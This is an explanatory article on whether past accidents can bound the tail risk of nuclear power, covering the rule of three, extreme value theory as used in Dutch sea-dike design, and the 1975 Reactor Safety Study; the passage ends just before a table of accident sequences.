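# Can past accidents bound the tail risk of nuclear power? Extreme value theory and its limits

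## What it means to bound a tail from past accidents

Nuclear power plants have supplied electricity since the 1950s, and very few have had a severe accident, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down and radioactive material may escape. The worst of these accidents cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Tail risk is the part of a risk that comes from such rare, very large losses. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, provides methods for estimating it by extrapolating from past losses to losses larger than any so far. People disagree about how well this works for reactors.

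Analysts mostly agree on the data but draw different conclusions from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 20,551 reactor-years of operation in January 2026, with 415 reactors running. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. In *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, counts two major accidents in that experience, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, and concludes that the risk is "low and declining". Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, finds that there have already been too many accidents for the frequencies calculated by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to be right. PRA is the industry's method of calculating accident probabilities from chains of component failures and human errors. The physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted by the campaign group WISE International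 in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, goes further and speaks of "the inevitability of catastrophic accidents".

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has objected to the whole procedure. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, written for the commission, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) argue that past accidents are informative about future ones only if the plants are "exchangeable", meaning that they have identical designs and operate under the same conditions. Reactors differ a great deal, and owners have improved them over the decades.

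This disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it arises because people are bounding different quantities. To bound a quantity is to name a ceiling and have good grounds for thinking that the true value lies below it. One might want to bound at least three quantities here: how often a severe accident happens, how large the largest one can be, and the expected loss per year, which is the frequency multiplied by the mean severity.

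Past accidents can bound how often accidents happen much more tightly than how bad they can be. Suppose an industry has had ten accidents in 10,000 plant-years, each costing $1 billion. Its accident frequency is fairly well known, with a best estimate of one per 1,000 plant-years and a 95% upper limit of about 1.7 per 1,000 by standard methods. If every accident costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million per plant-year. But suppose instead that 99% of accidents cost $1 billion and 1% cost $1 trillion. The mean accident then costs about $11 billion, the expected loss is about $11 million per plant-year, and the largest possible accident is a thousand times worse than anything on record. Even in this second case, there is about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) that all ten accidents would cost $1 billion. It is very hard to tell the two cases apart from the record alone, because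 10,000 observations of whether an accident happens yielded only ten observations of how bad an accident is.

Multiplying a ceiling on accident frequency by a ceiling on accident size gives a ceiling on expected loss. In the example, 1.7 accidents per 1,000 plant-years times $1 trillion per accident is $1.7 billion per plant-year. This bound is valid but close to useless, because it is 1,700 times the expected loss estimated from the record. The $1 trillion ceiling also has to come from a source other than the record.

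### Core damage, INES and the exceedance curve

Most frequency studies count core damage, overheating that destroys a substantial part of a reactor's fuel, though they set the threshold differently. The NRC distinguishes core damage from core melt, a later and worse state, but Siu and colleagues note that some risk assessments treat the two as equivalent because melt follows damage so quickly. Core damage frequency is the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026), a survey of national rules, lists many countries that aim for no more than one per 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and one per 100,000 at new ones.

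These probabilities are small for a single reactor, but they add up across the fleet. If all 415 reactors ran at exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, core damage would occur somewhere in the world about once every 24 years, and the chance of at least one case in fifty years would be 87%. An accident that is very unlikely at any given plant can therefore be very likely across the fleet, and some of the disagreement between the industry and its critics comes only from this difference.

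A reactor can melt after it has shut down, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima. Control rods stop the chain reaction almost at once, but the fragments of already split atoms are radioactive and go on giving off heat as they decay. According to the World Nuclear Association, this decay heat starts at about 7% of the reactor's previous power and falls to 1% after two hours and 0.5% after a day. The glossary entry *decay heat* from BASE, the German federal office for nuclear waste safety, gives about 5% for the first seconds. For a reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is still 30 megawatts, which pumps have to carry away to a river, the sea or the air. If the pumps lose power for long enough, the water around the fuel boils off, and melting can begin within hours. Safety after shutdown therefore depends on supporting equipment, such as generators, switchgear and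 pumps. This matters for the statistics because a single flood or fire can disable a plant's main supply and its backups together.

The best-known measure of severity is the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which runs from 0 to 7 and classes levels 4 and above as accidents. The IAEA, in *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, describes each level as about ten times more severe than the one below. It also warns against using the scale to compare the safety of plants or countries, and participation is voluntary. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) identifies a more serious problem for statistical use, which is that a near miss can score at most 3, however close it came to disaster. If each level is ten times more severe than the one below, an event that had a 10% chance of becoming a level 7 disaster ought to count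 as a 6.

A higher INES level also doesn't always mean a higher cost. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the 2007 earthquake that shut down the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan cost $12.6 billion to $16.1 billion, mostly in lost output, but its INES level is 0. An accident at Chernobyl's unit 1 in 1982 is rated 5 and cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. A bound on "large accidents" therefore means little unless it specifies how size is measured.

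Once there is a unit of loss, the risk can be drawn as an exceedance curve, which shows the probability that losses in a year will exceed each size x. The curve never rises as x grows. Its height at the threshold for a severe accident is approximately the yearly frequency of such accidents, provided they are rare. The point where it reaches zero, if there is one, is the largest possible loss, and the area beneath it is the expected loss per year. Past accidents determine the curve fairly well for smaller losses, but there are no data beyond the largest loss so far.

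Some regulators write their limits in this form. According to Gordon and colleagues' survey, the Netherlands limits the yearly risk of killing n people off site through the direct effects of high doses to 0.001/n², for n above 10. That is 1 in 10 million for a hundred deaths and 1 in a billion for a thousand. If we read the limit as an exceedance curve, the square means that each tenfold range of death tolls adds a tenth as much to the expected deaths as the range below it. Under a limit of 0.001/n, every range would add the same amount, and the expected total would grow without end unless something else capped the number of deaths.

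### The rule of three

What can one conclude if the event in question has never happened? Suppose each of n trials has the same small chance p of producing it, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no event at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 trials without an event, the 95% upper limit is about 3 in 1,000. If p were higher than that, 1,000 trials would pass without an event less than one time in twenty. This is a weaker statement than saying there is a 95% probability that p lies below the limit, which would require a prior view about p. If the record contains one event, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, and with two events it rises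 to about 6.3.

No accident in 20,551 reactor-years has released more radioactivity than Chernobyl, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 1.5 such accidents per 10,000 reactor-years. Across 415 reactors, that would be one every sixteen or seventeen years. (Setting the threshold after looking at the data, which would normally invalidate such a calculation, does no harm here because the chance that the largest of n independent losses falls short of a level that each exceeds with probability p is again (1 − p)ⁿ.) Few people would think the true rate is anywhere near that high, but their reasons have to come from engineering, since the absence of such accidents is not enough. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 this way would take 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident, or more than seven centuries with today's fleet.

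Accidents provide evidence about the accident rate much sooner than an accident-free record does. If the rate were 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the expected number of accidents so far would be about 0.2, and the chance of three or more would be about 1 in 800. This is roughly why Raju can reach a confident conclusion from so few events. Siu and colleagues can challenge the calculation's assumption that a reactor-year in the 1970s and one in the 2020s are the same kind of trial.

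That constant rate is the first assumption of the rule of three. If the chance of an accident varied from plant to plant and year to year, the rule still holds approximately, but only for the average over past reactor-years. Applying it to next year, or to a particular plant, also assumes that that year or plant resembles the average. The limit is too high if reactors have become safer, and too low if conditions have worsened.

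The second assumption is independence, which can be badly wrong for reactors on the same site. One tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima. If reactors always failed in groups of three, n reactor-years without an accident would count as only n/3 independent trials, and the upper limit on each reactor's accident rate would triple.

The rule also needs complete reporting. If half of all events go unrecorded, the limit doubles. Core damage at a commercial reactor is hard to hide for long, so the assumption is probably close to true for that event, but it is less likely to hold for smaller ones. In the database that Wheatley and colleagues compiled, North America has 55% of the power-plant events with potential relevance to core safety and 29% of the world's reactor-years, while Eastern Europe has 9% of the events and 15% of the reactor-years. Some of that gap may reflect real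 differences between plants. But Wheatley and colleagues emphasize differences in how openly regulators publish, and the figures are not good evidence that Eastern European reactors were several times safer.

### Thin and heavy tails

The rule of three concerns only whether an event happens. We can learn more about severity from past records for some kinds of quantity than for others, as the contrast between human heights and city sizes shows.

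Adding the tallest person in medical history, who stood 2.72 metres, to a random sample of a thousand adults raises the average height by about a millimetre. The tallest people in two such samples would probably differ by only a few centimetres. Heights have a thin tail, meaning that extreme values are rare and not very extreme, so a moderate sample gives a good idea of both the average and the likely maximum.

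If we add greater Tokyo, with some 37 million people, to a thousand towns of 20,000 each, the average population nearly triples, because Tokyo has more inhabitants than all the towns together. City sizes have a heavy tail. A sample that misses the largest cities will give an average that is much too low, and the sample may show no sign of the error. The largest city in such a sample is also a poor guide to the largest that exists.

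A heavy-tailed risk can still be measured when there is enough data. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* observes that plentiful historical data have allowed scientists to work out the distribution of losses from fires, hurricanes and dam failures. Reactor accidents seem to combine a heavy tail with very little data. Wheatley and colleagues estimate that three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, account for about 80% of the total cost of 870 events at civilian nuclear facilities. Most of the cost they assign to Three Mile Island is for safety improvements that regulators then required at other plants. They accept that one could arguably leave these out, but a few accidents would still account for most of the total. The average cost per event therefore depends mostly on those few accidents, and a fourth on the same scale would change it considerably.

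## Dutch sea dikes: extreme value theory with a long, uniform record

Some methods of extreme value theory grew out of work on Dutch sea dikes, where the data are far better than for reactor accidents. Dutch engineers have measured the sea level at Hook of Holland (Hoek van Holland), where the waterway to Rotterdam meets the North Sea, since the 1860s. The gauge there measures one quantity in one place and records about 706 high tides a year. The heights also have a fairly thin tail, so if past extremes can bound future ones anywhere, they should do so here.

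### The 1953 flood and the 1-in-10,000 level

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm coincided with a spring tide, and the sea breached the dikes of the southwestern Netherlands in some 500 places. The flood killed 1,835 people and drove more than 72,000 from their homes, according to the final report of the Delta Committee (1962), a group of experts the government asked in February 1953 to work out how to protect the coast. At Hook of Holland the sea rose to 3.85 m above NAP, the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The previous record, from 1894, was 3.28 m.

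Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, a rule that fails when a higher flood comes. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder found a better method. He counted how many high tides at Hook of Holland had exceeded each level and plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale, and the points fell close to a straight line. The mathematician David van Dantzig, who advised the committee, explained in a 1954 lecture, *Mathematical Problems Raised by the Flood Disaster 1953*, that such a line means the tail is exponential, so the number of tides exceeding a level halves with each fixed rise in that level. He put this "halving height" at about 18 cm for all high tides and about 23 cm for tides during winter storms on the most dangerous tracks.

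The committee that set the Dutch standard started from a water level, though accounts often start from the probability. *On the Estimation of the Extreme-Value Index and Large Quantile Estimation* (Dekkers and de Haan, 1989) describes a government requirement that the sea should rise above the dikes with a probability of only 1 in 10,000 a year, which left statisticians to find the height. The committee began with the 1953 level, which was the sum of an astronomical tide of 0.81 m and a storm surge of 3.04 m. The tide could have reached 1.25 m two weeks earlier, and the surge had stood at 3.30 m a few hours before high water, which together make 4.55 m. A longer storm, or one on a slightly different track, could have pushed the water higher still, and the committee's meteorologists did not think a surge of 5 m impossible. The engineer Johan van Veen, a member of the committee, had already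 reached 4.75 m by a similar sum in a note of June 1953. The committee settled on 5 m above NAP. It added that nobody could name an absolute maximum, because the surge, unlike the tide, has no known upper limit.

The committee only then asked how often the sea would reach 5 m. In the century from 1859 to 1958 it had risen above 2.91 m seven times, above 3.00 m twice and above 3.28 m once. Below about 3 m there were enough points to make the curve clear. Above that, many lines fitted equally well. The committee picked one as a "working line" and read off a frequency of about 1 in 10,000 a year for 5 m. Its advisers at the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam called 5 m "not entirely unacceptable" as the 10,000-year level, "although on the low side".

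Van Dantzig's halving heights show how loosely the data fixed this frequency. If we start from seven floods above 2.91 m in a century and halve the frequency for every additional 23 cm, the sea exceeds 5 m about once in 8,000 years. With a halving height of 18 cm, it does so about once in 45,000 years. The 5 cm difference hardly matters for ordinary storms, but it changes the estimate at 5 m almost sixfold.

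The committee also checked the level by finding, for each area, the dike height that minimized the cost of higher dikes plus the value of an imaginary insurance premium against the remaining risk of flooding. For the densely populated coast of central Holland, the best height was not much below 5 m. The report admits that the result varied greatly with the assumptions and that nobody could properly express loss of life in money. For the southwest and the north, where less was at stake, the committee accepted levels that the sea would exceed about once in 4,000 years.

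### Why maxima follow one family of curves

Van Dantzig said the exponential line had "no theoretical foundation", but it fitted and nobody had a better curve. Dekkers and de Haan explain that if the probability of interest is smaller than one divided by the number of observations, the data alone cannot determine the corresponding level, so the analyst has to assume something about the distribution. Extreme value theory requires a weaker assumption than choosing a particular curve.

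The oldest version of the theory works with block maxima. The analyst cuts the record into blocks, usually years, and keeps only the highest value in each. Suppose a year has n independent high tides, each with a chance Q(x) of exceeding the level x. The chance that the year's maximum stays below x is then

(1 − Q(x))ⁿ ≈ e^(−nQ(x))

which is the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied to every level x at once. If the tail is exponential, with Q(x) = e^(−x/σ), the right-hand side becomes exp(−n e^(−x/σ)). Since n = e^(ln n), we can rewrite this as exp(−e^(−(x − σ ln n)/σ)). Adding more tides to the year therefore moves the whole curve up by σ ln n and leaves its shape alone. Statisticians call this curve the Gumbel distribution.

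The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem extends this result to a huge class of starting distributions. Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent values from the same distribution. Suppose that, after we subtract some number bₙ and divide by some positive number aₙ, the distribution of Mₙ settles down to a fixed curve as n grows, and that this curve does not put all its weight on a single value. Then, apart from a shift and a stretch, the curve must be

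G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), for 1 + ξx > 0

When ξ is 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel curve exp(−e^(−x)). The family of curves for all values of ξ is called the generalized extreme value distribution. The theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. To describe how the largest of many values behaves, one needs only a location, a scale and the shape parameter ξ, not the whole distribution of ordinary values.

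Van Dantzig fitted a straight line to 49 years of annual maxima. *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017) repeats his analysis with this three-parameter curve and a 137-year Dutch gauge record, and calculates uncertainty ranges for water levels with return periods of up to 10,000 years.

### Exceedances over a threshold

Using only annual maxima wastes data. If three large storms strike in one winter, the analysis leaves out two of them but still includes the low maximum of a calm year. Choosing a threshold u and keeping every value above it uses the data more efficiently.

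The theorem for this method carries the names of James Pickands, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan. De Haan is a Dutch mathematician who spent years on the dike problem and later gave an account of the work in *Fighting the arch–enemy with mathematics* (1990). The theorem holds for exactly the distributions whose maxima settle down as described above. As u rises towards the top of such a distribution, the amounts y by which values exceed u come to follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

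P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a scale, in metres for sea levels, and ξ is the same shape parameter as before. The sign of ξ makes a great deal of difference:

- If ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). This is Wemelsfelder's straight line, with a halving height of σ ln 2. The normal distribution also belongs here, although its tail approaches the line slowly.
- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. On Wemelsfelder's plot the line flattens out, so that very high values are much more likely than the straight line would suggest. Once ξ reaches 1, the mean is infinite. Pareto fits to the costs of nuclear accidents use this kind of tail.
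- If ξ is negative, there is a finite maximum, which lies σ/|ξ| above the threshold.

It is now a short step to the level that a dike builder needs. Suppose the sea exceeds u on average λ times a year. It then exceeds a higher level x on average λ(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) times a year. Setting this equal to 1/T and solving for x gives the return level for a return period of T years:

x = u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1), or x = u + σ ln(λT) if ξ = 0

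The sea has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the 10,000-year level in any given year, or about 1% in a century. Nuclear regulators also require accurate estimates of this level, according to *Accounting for Seasonality in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022). *Mathematical aspects of assessing extreme events for the safety of nuclear plants* (Potempski and Borysiewicz, 2015) lists both theorems among the tools for judging floods, storms and other natural hazards at reactor sites.

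### How much depends on ξ

An invented example shows how sensitive the formula is. Suppose the sea at some gauge exceeds 2.0 m five times a year on average, and the scale σ is 0.30 m. The formula gives these return levels for three values of ξ:

| Return period | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | 3.4 m |
| 100 years | 3.4 m | 3.9 m | 4.6 m |
| 10,000 years | 4.0 m | 5.2 m | 7.9 m |
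| 1,000,000 years | 4.4 m | 6.6 m | 13.0 m |

The three columns differ by less than half a metre at ten years but by almost four metres at 10,000 years. An engineer who believes ξ is 0 would build the dike to 5.2 m. If ξ is 0.1, the sea will rise above that dike about once in 300 years. If ξ is −0.1, the sea will never reach the top, because the highest possible level is 5.0 m.

A century of measurements, with about 500 exceedances, could barely tell these cases apart. Under ideal conditions, the standard error of the usual (maximum likelihood) estimate of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for k exceedances. With 500 exceedances and a true ξ of 0, the standard error is about 0.045, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.09, nearly the whole range of the table. With the error in σ included, the 95% interval for the 10,000-year level runs from about 4.0 m to 6.5 m. Almost all of this uncertainty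 comes from the shape parameter, ξ. If we knew that ξ was exactly 0 and had to estimate only σ, the interval would shrink to about 0.3 m either side of 5.2 m.

The error in ξ shrinks only with the square root of the number of exceedances, k, so more data would help slowly. Estimating ξ to within 0.01 would take about 40,000 exceedances, or 8,000 years of measurements at five exceedances a year.

The real estimates for Hook of Holland are about as uncertain as the invented one. The Dutch water authority's statistical study of the basic dike levels (Rijkswaterstaat, 1993), which de Haan co-wrote, gave a 95% interval of 3.1 m to 6.9 m for the 10,000-year level. Engineers used the study for many years to design and test the coastal defences. The Delta Committee's 5 m lies in the middle of the interval, but the interval is so wide that this is only weak support. The lower end isn't credible, since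 the sea rose above 3.1 m in both 1894 and 1953. A symmetric interval describes the error poorly when, as in the table, the level can be wrong by much more upwards than downwards.

Another way to test the method is to split the record and see whether the parts agree. In a preprint on coastal flooding, De Valk and van den Brink (2024), of the Dutch meteorological institute KNMI, fitted a generalized Pareto tail to the highest 1% of high tides at Hook of Holland since 1887, after correcting for long-term trends. The full record gave an interval about 2 m wide for the 10,000-year level. They then fitted the years up to 1955 and the years after 1955 separately, and the two estimates differed by almost the full width of that interval. Estimates from the even and odd years differed by a similar amount. The years after 1955 gave a fairly narrow interval, and the estimate from the full record lay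 far outside it, so an analyst with only those years would have reported far too small an error.

The 1953 flood causes some of this instability, since a single storm can pull the estimate of ξ upwards. Van Dantzig's colleague Jan Hemelrijk noticed a related problem. The mathematicians had begun part of their work because of the disaster, so their data ended just after a record rather than at a random time, which can make extremes look more common than they are. Hemelrijk suggested either leaving out the 1953 observation or adding invented, uneventful years. Van Dantzig decided the correction was unnecessary because the 1953 level did not depart significantly from the fitted curve. Accident statistics compiled in response to an accident can have the same bias.

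### Choosing the threshold

The calculation with 500 exceedances took the threshold as given, but the analyst has to choose it. A low threshold gives more data and a smaller random error. However, the theorem only describes what happens as the threshold rises, and the ordinary tides just above a low threshold may follow a different curve from the great storms. There are so many of these tides that they would dominate the fit, and the error they introduced would grow with the extrapolation. A high threshold avoids this error but leaves very few points.

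Analysts usually look for the lowest threshold above which the theory seems to hold. They can plot the average excess over u against u. For a generalized Pareto tail with ξ below 1, the average excess is σ/(1 − ξ) and changes linearly with u, so a bend in the plot suggests that the threshold is still too low. They can also estimate ξ at many thresholds and look for a range in which it stays roughly constant. Both checks require judgement, because the plots become erratic at the high thresholds where the theory should work best.

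In the published version of *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data* (2025), de Valk and van den Brink use the highest 1.2% of high tides, about eight a year. They chose this share by testing the method on artificial data from a known distribution, then checked it with plots of the second kind.

Dekkers and de Haan worked out how the choice should change as a record grows. Their method estimates ξ from the gaps between a few of the largest observations. The estimate converges only if the number of large observations used grows without limit while their share of the record shrinks to zero. To extrapolate beyond the data, the method scales up a gap from within the record, "like a surgeon who uses a piece of skin from elsewhere".

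For some distributions, the number of large observations that can be used grows very slowly with the sample size. With normally distributed data, the standard error formula holds only if that number grows more slowly than the square of the logarithm of the sample size. Lengthening a record of high tides from 100 years to 1,000 would raise that limit by less than 50%.

### Why storm surges roughly meet the conditions

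The two theorems apply only if the values come from one stable process, large values don't depend too strongly on each other, and the tail is regular enough for the limit to exist. In practice, extrapolation also requires a record with enough large values to show what the tail looks like.

No amount of data can confirm that the tail stays regular beyond the largest observation. Van Dantzig explained this with a die. Suppose someone throws a perfect cube many times and measures the height of its highest point above the table, with a small measuring error. Every reading will be close to one edge length, and a curve fitted to the readings will give almost no chance of a reading above 1.1 edge lengths. But if the edges and corners are slightly worn, the die will occasionally come to rest on an edge or a corner, at a height of about 1.4 or 1.7 edge lengths. Until this first happens, the readings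 don't show that it can. After n throws without such an event, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n by the rule of three.

Extrapolation at Hook of Holland therefore has to be justified partly by knowledge of the North Sea. Dangerous surges there come mainly from one kind of storm, the large winter depressions that form outside the tropics. De Valk and van den Brink argue that basic physics governs these storms and that their development does not depend much on poorly understood details. Extrapolation can fail where two kinds of event mix, as when both slow-moving weather fronts and thunderstorms produce extreme rainfall, or where the physics changes at some level, as when waves in shallow water grow high enough to break. Neither seems to be a serious problem for surges on this coast, although van Dantzig worried that the North Sea might resonate with certain storms and produce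 unexpectedly high water.

Physics also helps to estimate ξ. The force of the wind on the water is nearly proportional to the square of the wind speed, and so is the surge. Several studies of wind records have found that the tail of the squared wind speed has a ξ close to 0. This evidence from outside the tide gauge record excludes many of the values of ξ that are consistent with a century of water levels.

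Dependence between high tides is a minor difficulty. One storm can raise two or more successive high tides, which then count as a single event. Statisticians correct for this with the extremal index, which is one divided by the average number of values in such a cluster. De Valk and van den Brink found that this clustering practically disappears at the highest levels, so they set the index to 1. The two high tides of a day are more than twelve hours apart, and a storm severe enough to produce an extreme level rarely produces a second.

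The Dutch record covers more than a century of high tides, with about a thousand values above the threshold that de Valk and van den Brink use. Few other hazards have a record this long and uniform. The record of tsunami heights relevant to Fukushima, for example, is much sparser.

Even a perfect estimate of the sea's return level would not fully determine the flood risk, because waves can make a sea wall fail at a moderate water level. De Haan and de Ronde (1998), in *Sea and Wind*, therefore studied water levels and wave heights together, using 828 observations from storms over 13 years, to estimate the probability that the sea wall at Petten in North Holland would fail. A return level also does not measure the losses when the sea exceeds it. *Optimization of multiple storm surge risk mitigation strategies for an Island City* (2018) makes this objection to flood planning that relies on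 a single level. The Delta standard fixes one point on the exceedance curve for water heights. Constructing the curve for damage requires separate estimates of how dikes fail and of what lies behind them.

### Eight thousand years of simulated storms

Dutch law now sets stricter flood standards than the Delta Committee did. The maximum allowed frequency of coastal flooding ranges from once in 5,000 years to once in a million years, depending on the location. The strictest limit applies to a stretch of dike near a nuclear power plant. Waves can cause a flood at a relatively low water level, and engineers have to allow for other uncertainties too. De Valk and van den Brink therefore conclude that engineers need estimates of sea levels with return periods of ten million years, although the tide gauge record is only about 140 years long.

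De Valk and van den Brink used simulated storms from archived weather forecasts. The archive of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts contains 25 to 50 seasonal forecasts for the start of each month since 1981, each running for seven months. After the first few weeks, forecasts with the same start date differ so much that each contains its own sequence of storms, which need not have occurred in reality. De Valk and van den Brink discarded the first month of every forecast, which left more than 8,000 years of weather under the climate of recent decades. They then fed the simulated winds and air pressures into a model of tides and surges on the North Sea, and obtained 8,000 years of high tides at each Dutch gauge.

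Weather models have errors, and in this archive the winds over the North Sea are somewhat too weak. The method therefore takes only the shape of the tail from the simulations, and takes the location and scale from the real gauge. If a model makes every surge 10% or 20 cm too low, the shape parameter stays the same. The gauge record is long enough to correct errors of this kind, but not to determine the shape. De Valk and van den Brink replace the generalized Pareto distribution with a related family, the generalized Weibull, which distinguishes between slightly heavier and slightly lighter tails among those with ξ = 0.

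The main evidence for the simulated shape is that different models agree on it. De Valk and van den Brink compared the archive with a regional climate model that has a considerably different resolution and treatment of friction at the sea surface. The estimates of ξ for the force of the wind differed by only 0.026 on average over the southern and central North Sea. An earlier report by KNMI (2023) compared the simulated water levels with measurements at six gauges. For common high tides, the shape estimates were somewhat lower in the simulations than in the measurements, with a clear underestimate only at Delfzijl in the northeast. This is fairly good support, but the measured shapes are so uncertain at the highest levels that agreement with them is not a severe test.

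The simulations lower the estimated frequency of the 1953 flood level at Hook of Holland. The Delta Committee had put it at about 1 in 300 a year, while De Valk and van den Brink estimate 0.0011, or about 1 in 900. Earlier estimates from measurements alone were higher because the data included the 1953 storm, which influenced the shape of the fitted tail. At the new frequency, a 132-year record would have about a 14% chance of containing such a level. The flood was unusual, but nothing suggests that it involved a process absent from the other storms.

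The simulations reduced the total uncertainty in the ten-million-year level by a factor of 2.4 on average compared with fitting the same type of tail to measurements alone, and by a factor of 5.1 compared with a generalized Pareto fit to measurements. If sampling error were the only problem, replacing 140 years of measurements with 8,000 simulated years could reduce the uncertainty by a factor of up to 7.6. The gain is smaller partly because de Valk and van den Brink allow for unknown errors in the models. They represent these errors by a standard deviation of 0.1 in the shape parameter, which they describe as a crude estimate. Part of the uncertainty therefore now comes from the models rather than the short record, and this part is harder to measure.

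The northern gauges show that this is a real concern. At Hook of Holland and IJmuiden, the scale of the simulated tail has to be increased by about 15% to match the measurements, mostly because the simulated winds are too weak. At the three gauges on the Wadden Sea, the shallow water behind the northern islands, the correction is 22% to 28%. De Valk and van den Brink suspect that the surge model leaves out something that happens there in severe storms, but they don't know what it is.

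Probabilistic risk assessment is the nearest equivalent for reactors, since it also calculates the frequency of events that have not happened. Forecasters, however, compare their weather models with real weather every day, and largely the same processes produce ordinary and extreme winter storms. A reactor risk assessment has to combine failures that engineers have mostly seen one at a time.

### Sea-level rise and a moving baseline

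All these estimates assume stationarity, but the sea level at the Dutch coast is not stationary. The usual remedy is to remove the trend first. In the supplement to their preprint, de Valk and van den Brink describe fitting a smooth curve to the yearly average of high tides and using it to convert every measurement to 2019 conditions. At five of the six gauges, high tides had risen faster than the mean sea level, largely because of hydraulic engineering works. The correction assumes that extreme high tides rise by the same amount as the average high tide. The adjusted extremes show no clear trend.

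But the record is too short to rule out a trend in the storms. The difference de Valk and van den Brink found between the years before and after 1955 was not statistically significant, and they concluded that they could not yet distinguish a trend from a random fluctuation over decades. Van Dantzig warned in 1954 that slow changes of this kind "might play havoc with all statistical predictions".

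A steady rise in the mean sea level is the easier part of the problem, because engineers can add it to the return level. It still makes extreme levels much more frequent. In the invented example with ξ = 0 and a scale of 0.30 m, a rise of 21 cm doubles the frequency with which the sea exceeds any given high level, and a rise of 69 cm multiplies it by ten. The 10,000-year level that a dike was built for would then become the 1,000-year level. Because return levels change from year to year, the standard has a definite meaning only once a designer has decided how long the dike should last. The designer also has to rely on climate projections for the future rise, and these have large uncertainties of their own.

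A change in the shape of the tail would be worse, because no simple addition can correct for it. De Valk and van den Brink's method can carry over to a warmer climate if the shape stays the same, but they point out that the shape may change, for example if storms that began as tropical cyclones start to reach the North Sea. Such storms would form a separate population with its own tail, and neither the gauge record nor simulations of today's climate would show how high they could drive the water.

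## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

American engineers who wanted to know how often a reactor would melt had almost no data, whereas Dutch statisticians had a century of high tides to extrapolate from. When the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ordered an estimate in 1972, no large water-cooled power reactor in the country had ever melted its fuel, and even by 1975 these reactors had run for a total of only about 200 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that many reactor-years without a meltdown implies a rate below about 15 in 1,000 per reactor-year. Few people thought the rate was close to that high, but nobody could say how much lower it was.

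Analysts estimated the severity of reactor accidents before they estimated their frequency. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a very bad accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts on the likelihood of such an accident and settled on about 1 in a million per reactor-year, while admitting that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

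The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) was the first large attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The project began under the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC took it over in January 1975. Rasmussen's team estimated the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more likely ones. Nobody has ever seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but the probability can be calculated from the chance of a single head: 0.5 to the fiftieth power, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. Where an event can't be broken up, the report recommends extrapolation, as the Dutch had done, but only over short distances. If a river has reached 35 feet, an engineer may be able to estimate how often it will reach 40 feet, but perhaps not 50.

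The coin calculation works because the flips are independent. Earlier engineers had multiplied the failure probabilities of machine parts in the same way and often got results too small to fit common experience. Reactors are hard to assess mostly because some failures are not independent.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

The analysis starts with an initiating event, which disrupts the plant's normal operation. Rasmussen's team sorted these events into two groups. In a loss-of-coolant accident, cooling water escapes through a break or an open valve. A transient is any other event that requires the reactor to shut down, such as the loss of outside power.

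The analyst works forwards from each initiating event through an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Four systems would give sixteen sequences, but if one of them is electric power and the other three depend on it, they all fail when the power fails, and only nine sequences are possible. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way.

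The branch probabilities usually come from fault trees. The analyst starts from the failure of a system and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The probabilities of two faults roughly add if either is enough to cause the failure, and multiply if both are needed and the faults are independent. Failure rates for single pumps, valves and switches are much easier to find than those for whole safety systems, partly because other industries use the same parts.

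Suppose, in an invented example, that a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. One time in 10,000 the electric power then fails, which disables both the cooling and the equipment that protects the containment building around the reactor. If the power stays on, either of two pumps can cool the core, and each pump fails one time in 100. Both therefore fail one time in 10,000. If the core melts while the power is on, the containment fails one time in ten. The table gives the frequency of each sequence per 10 million reactor-years:

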